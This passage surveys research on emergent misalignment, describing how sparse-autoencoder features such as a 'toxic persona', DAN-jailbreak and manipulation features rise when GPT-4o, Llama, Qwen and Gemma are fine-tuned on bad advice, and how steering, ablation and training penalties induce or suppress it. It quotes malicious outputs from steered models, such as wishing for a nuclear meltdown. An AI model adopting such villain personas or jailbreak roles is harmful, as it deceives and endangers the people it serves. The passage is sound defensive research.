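The researchers measured the average strength of each feature on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They then ranked the features by the change

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

averaged over nine misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The dictionary had 2.1 million features. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

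The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", ranked tenth. In pretraining text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in conversations it is active on jailbreaks that have the model play a persona. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions much less malicious. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction.

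The toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the researchers' tests did not yet detect any misalignment. The feature does not control bad behaviour in general, since steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors. Steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

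### The search in Llama

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, describe a similar search in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work. They trained their own dictionaries, and the one for Llama is probably the chat dictionary that Yu and colleagues searched for moral foundations, since the descriptions match. About 0.5% of the text used to train the Llama dictionary was examples of misaligned behaviour.

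For Llama, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train the chat model on bad medical advice until it becomes misaligned.
2. Run the original and the retrained model on the medical questions, and record the residual stream at the last token before the reply.
3. Average the activity of each model and subtract, which gives the change $\delta = \bar{h}^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{before}}$.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and every decoder direction, and keep the 200 closest features.
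5. Steer with each of these features while the model answers 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and measure how much the probability of the bad option changes.
6. Have Claude label the features from their top passages and rate their relevance to misalignment, then choose the most interesting ones by hand.

Steering had the largest effects around layers 7 to 11, so Arditi and Chen concentrated on layer 11.

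Their ranking can pick out features that OpenAI's would miss. Suppose the activity on a token moves from (0.2, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.7). The change, (0.3, 0.4), points exactly along the fraud direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, so fraud gets a similarity of 1. But its raw score rises only from 0.36 to 0.86, still below its threshold of 1.0, so the feature is inactive both times and OpenAI's ranking would show no change.

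The table gives the ten features that Arditi and Chen highlight in layer 11, with shortened versions of Claude's labels.

| Feature | Similarity to the change | Automated label |
|---|---|---|
| 127533 | 0.134 | toxic or discriminatory speech, often in role-play prompts |
| 78960 | 0.127 | casual tone of "uncensored" AI replies |
| 117666 | 0.125 | step-by-step instructions, including violent ones in villain monologues |
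| 33274 | 0.119 | opposites, including "AntiGPT" jailbreaks |
| 91105 | 0.104 | manipulation and deception in conversation |
| 16205 | 0.090 | abusive relationships and psychological manipulation |
| 130649 | 0.088 | grandiose and supremacist language |
| 87027 | 0.081 | jailbreaks that tell the model to be evil |
| 110281 | 0.080 | deliberate nonsense |
| 63896 | 0.079 | scams and fraud |

The similarities are small, though higher than chance would be likely to produce. If the ten directions were at right angles to each other, they would together account for about 11% of the squared length of the change, so most of the change lies in other directions. The list is fairly stable. When Arditi repeated the training with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 features were the same every time, including all ten in the table.

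Training on good medical advice also strengthened these features, though less than bad advice did. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses the features and any further training partly undoes the suppression. Whatever the reason, a rise in one of these features doesn't show that a model has become malicious.

### What steering with the Llama features did

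Feature 87027 is most active on versions of the "DAN" (Do Anything Now) jailbreak prompt that ask for an evil character. When a user offered to grant the steered model one wish, it asked for a nuclear meltdown that would kill millions. When a model steered with feature 16205 was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it described isolating disobedient people and telling them that everything was their fault. These answers closely fit the text that activates each feature, a match that most labels on Neuronpedia lack.

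The nonsense feature also rose after the bad medical training, but it is not malicious. Steering with it produced advice to make money by folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time.

Arditi and Chen also removed all ten features at layer 11 of the misaligned model. The rate of misaligned answers fell significantly, though not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. They did not compare this with removing ten other features, so the result could partly reflect a general weakening of what the model had learned.

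A feature in Qwen is active on descriptions of cruelty and torture, and steering with it made the model describe taking pleasure in other people's suffering. This complicates the distinction between features for harmful subjects and features for a model's own behaviour, because a feature that seems from its page to represent a topic can change the character of the model's answers when steering adds enough of it. The same experiment would be worth trying with Gemma's general cruelty feature.

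Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* (2025) lists the Llama dictionaries, with layer 11 under the name "11-resid-post-aa", and visitors can try steering with the features themselves.

### A replication with controls

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues provided better evidence in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They trained each model once on harmful advice and once on sound advice in the same subject, then ranked features by the difference in their strength between the two versions. This should filter out features that rise after any training on medicine, law or computer security. For Llama they used Arditi and Chen's dictionaries, but averaged each feature's strength over the prompt's tokens, as OpenAI had done.

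They chose 33 candidate features for Llama, mostly by label, and four of them made a well-behaved version of the model malicious. Three of the four are in Arditi and Chen's table. The model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was both misaligned and coherent. The first row below shows how often the misaligned models gave such answers before steering. The other rows show the effect of adding a feature to a well-behaved model and subtracting it from models trained on harmful advice.

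| Feature | Added to a well-behaved model | Subtracted, medical | Subtracted, legal | Subtracted, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| 130649, grandiose praise | 24.6% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 16205, abusive control | 20.8% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| 87027, DAN jailbreaks | 7.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% | 23.8% |

The fourth feature, 77524, concerns irreverent parody, and adding it raised misalignment to 9.2%. A single feature can therefore produce about as much misalignment in Llama as training on harmful medical advice does. The results for the security models are less clear because many of their answers were incoherent before steering.

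Vetter and colleagues also ran a control that Yu and colleagues' steering experiment lacked, steering with 50 random features from the same lists of the 200 that had shifted most. In Llama, the best rate of coherent misalignment averaged 0.06% for random features and 2.22% for the chosen ones. Promising features got extra attempts at intermediate strengths, but that could hardly explain rates above 20%. Choosing features by their labels was therefore useful, even though most of the chosen features had no clear effect. How far a feature had shifted did not predict how well it steered.

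The strongest feature, 130649, is easy to miss when browsing feature pages because the words it promotes, which include "lin", "breakdown" and ".Actions", have no apparent connection to malice. Features in the catalogue from Llama's earlier layers tend to have unreadable lists of promoted words like this one.

### How closely the open features match GPT-4o's

The GPT-4o and Llama studies use nearly the same methods and find similar effects. Adding certain features makes the model malicious, and subtracting them makes a misaligned model behave better. Both models also have features that are highly active on jailbreak personas. This match is stronger than the ones with most of Claude's features, which are based on labels. As with Claude, however, outsiders can't test whether the features' activations match.

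No single Llama feature combines all the properties of the toxic persona. Feature 87027 has the most similar example texts, but only 7.1% of the answers it produced were misaligned. The stronger features concern propaganda and domestic abuse. Similarly, none of Jiralerspong and Bricken's shared features came close to their "evil" vector in the same model. Llama may represent malice in a more scattered way than GPT-4o, or OpenAI's much larger dictionary may have captured a direction that Arditi and Chen's missed.

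The training text could matter too. A Llama dictionary that Arditi and Chen trained only on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer relevant features than dictionaries whose training text included conversations. They consider this result preliminary, but it is a reason to doubt that Llama Scope would do as well. OpenAI succeeded with pretraining text alone, though its dictionary had 16 times as many features and was trained on 200 times as many tokens.

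Gemma 3 has a closer match. In the 27B chat model, Vetter and colleagues found feature 16410 at layer 31 of Gemma Scope 2. It is active on requests to play an "uncensored" or evil assistant, and makes the words "immoral", "unethical", "sinister" and "sadistic" more likely in the output. Adding it made 62.1% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful advice. Subtracting it lowered the rate from 35% to 5.4% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the one trained on legal advice. The steered model described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. This suggests the feature makes the model play a villain, which may be different from making it pursue harm.

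The researchers also ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents for feature 16410 had the clearest villain theme, much like the pretraining passages for OpenAI's toxic persona. Gemma 2 9B had seven features that induced misalignment, including one for megalomaniacal declarations that raised the misalignment rate to 35.9%. Subtracting that feature brought the rate below 1% in all three misaligned versions of the model.

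Training on text about villains doesn't seem to be enough to make models misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on the retrieved documents, lightly reformatted as answers, the models often became incoherent but rarely malicious. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material led to up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, compared with at most 4.0% for similar pairs based on random documents. The subject matter and form of the text therefore both have some effect, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

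### Blocking the features during training

If these features cause the misalignment, preventing them from changing should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in *BLOCK-EM*, using the Llama 3.1 8B chat model and a Goodfire dictionary. They compared the model before and after training on bad financial advice, then selected 20 features by their effects in both directions. Because the selection used no labels, it shows that the features control misalignment but not what concepts they represent. The search succeeded even though Goodfire says it removed toxic features from its released dictionaries.

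They then repeated the training with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ f^{\,\text{new}} - f^{\,\text{original}}\right)^2.$$

If the feature's strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25λ, and if it falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. For features that weaken with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The model can therefore learn the financial task as long as it doesn't move these features in the harmful direction.

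Without the penalty, 40% of answers to separate test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for models trained on bad advice in other subjects and on insecure code. With a fairly strong penalty, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the models still gave most of the bad advice they had been trained to give. Penalising 20 random features had no such effect.

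*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, describes a method that steers a model during training to stop it from acquiring an unwanted trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that blocking features prevented more misalignment than this method did for the same performance on the training task.

With further passes through the training data, the misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. Freezing all the layers after the blocked one did not prevent this, so changes to those layers were not essential to the return. Replacing the blocked layer's activity with the original model's eliminated the malicious answers, so the cause lay at that layer or earlier. When the researchers repeated their search on the model after misalignment had returned, they found other features in the same layer that could induce misalignment. Blocking these as well kept the rate of misalignment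 lower. Llama evidently has more than one internal way of producing malicious answers, and a list of 20 features covers only some of them.
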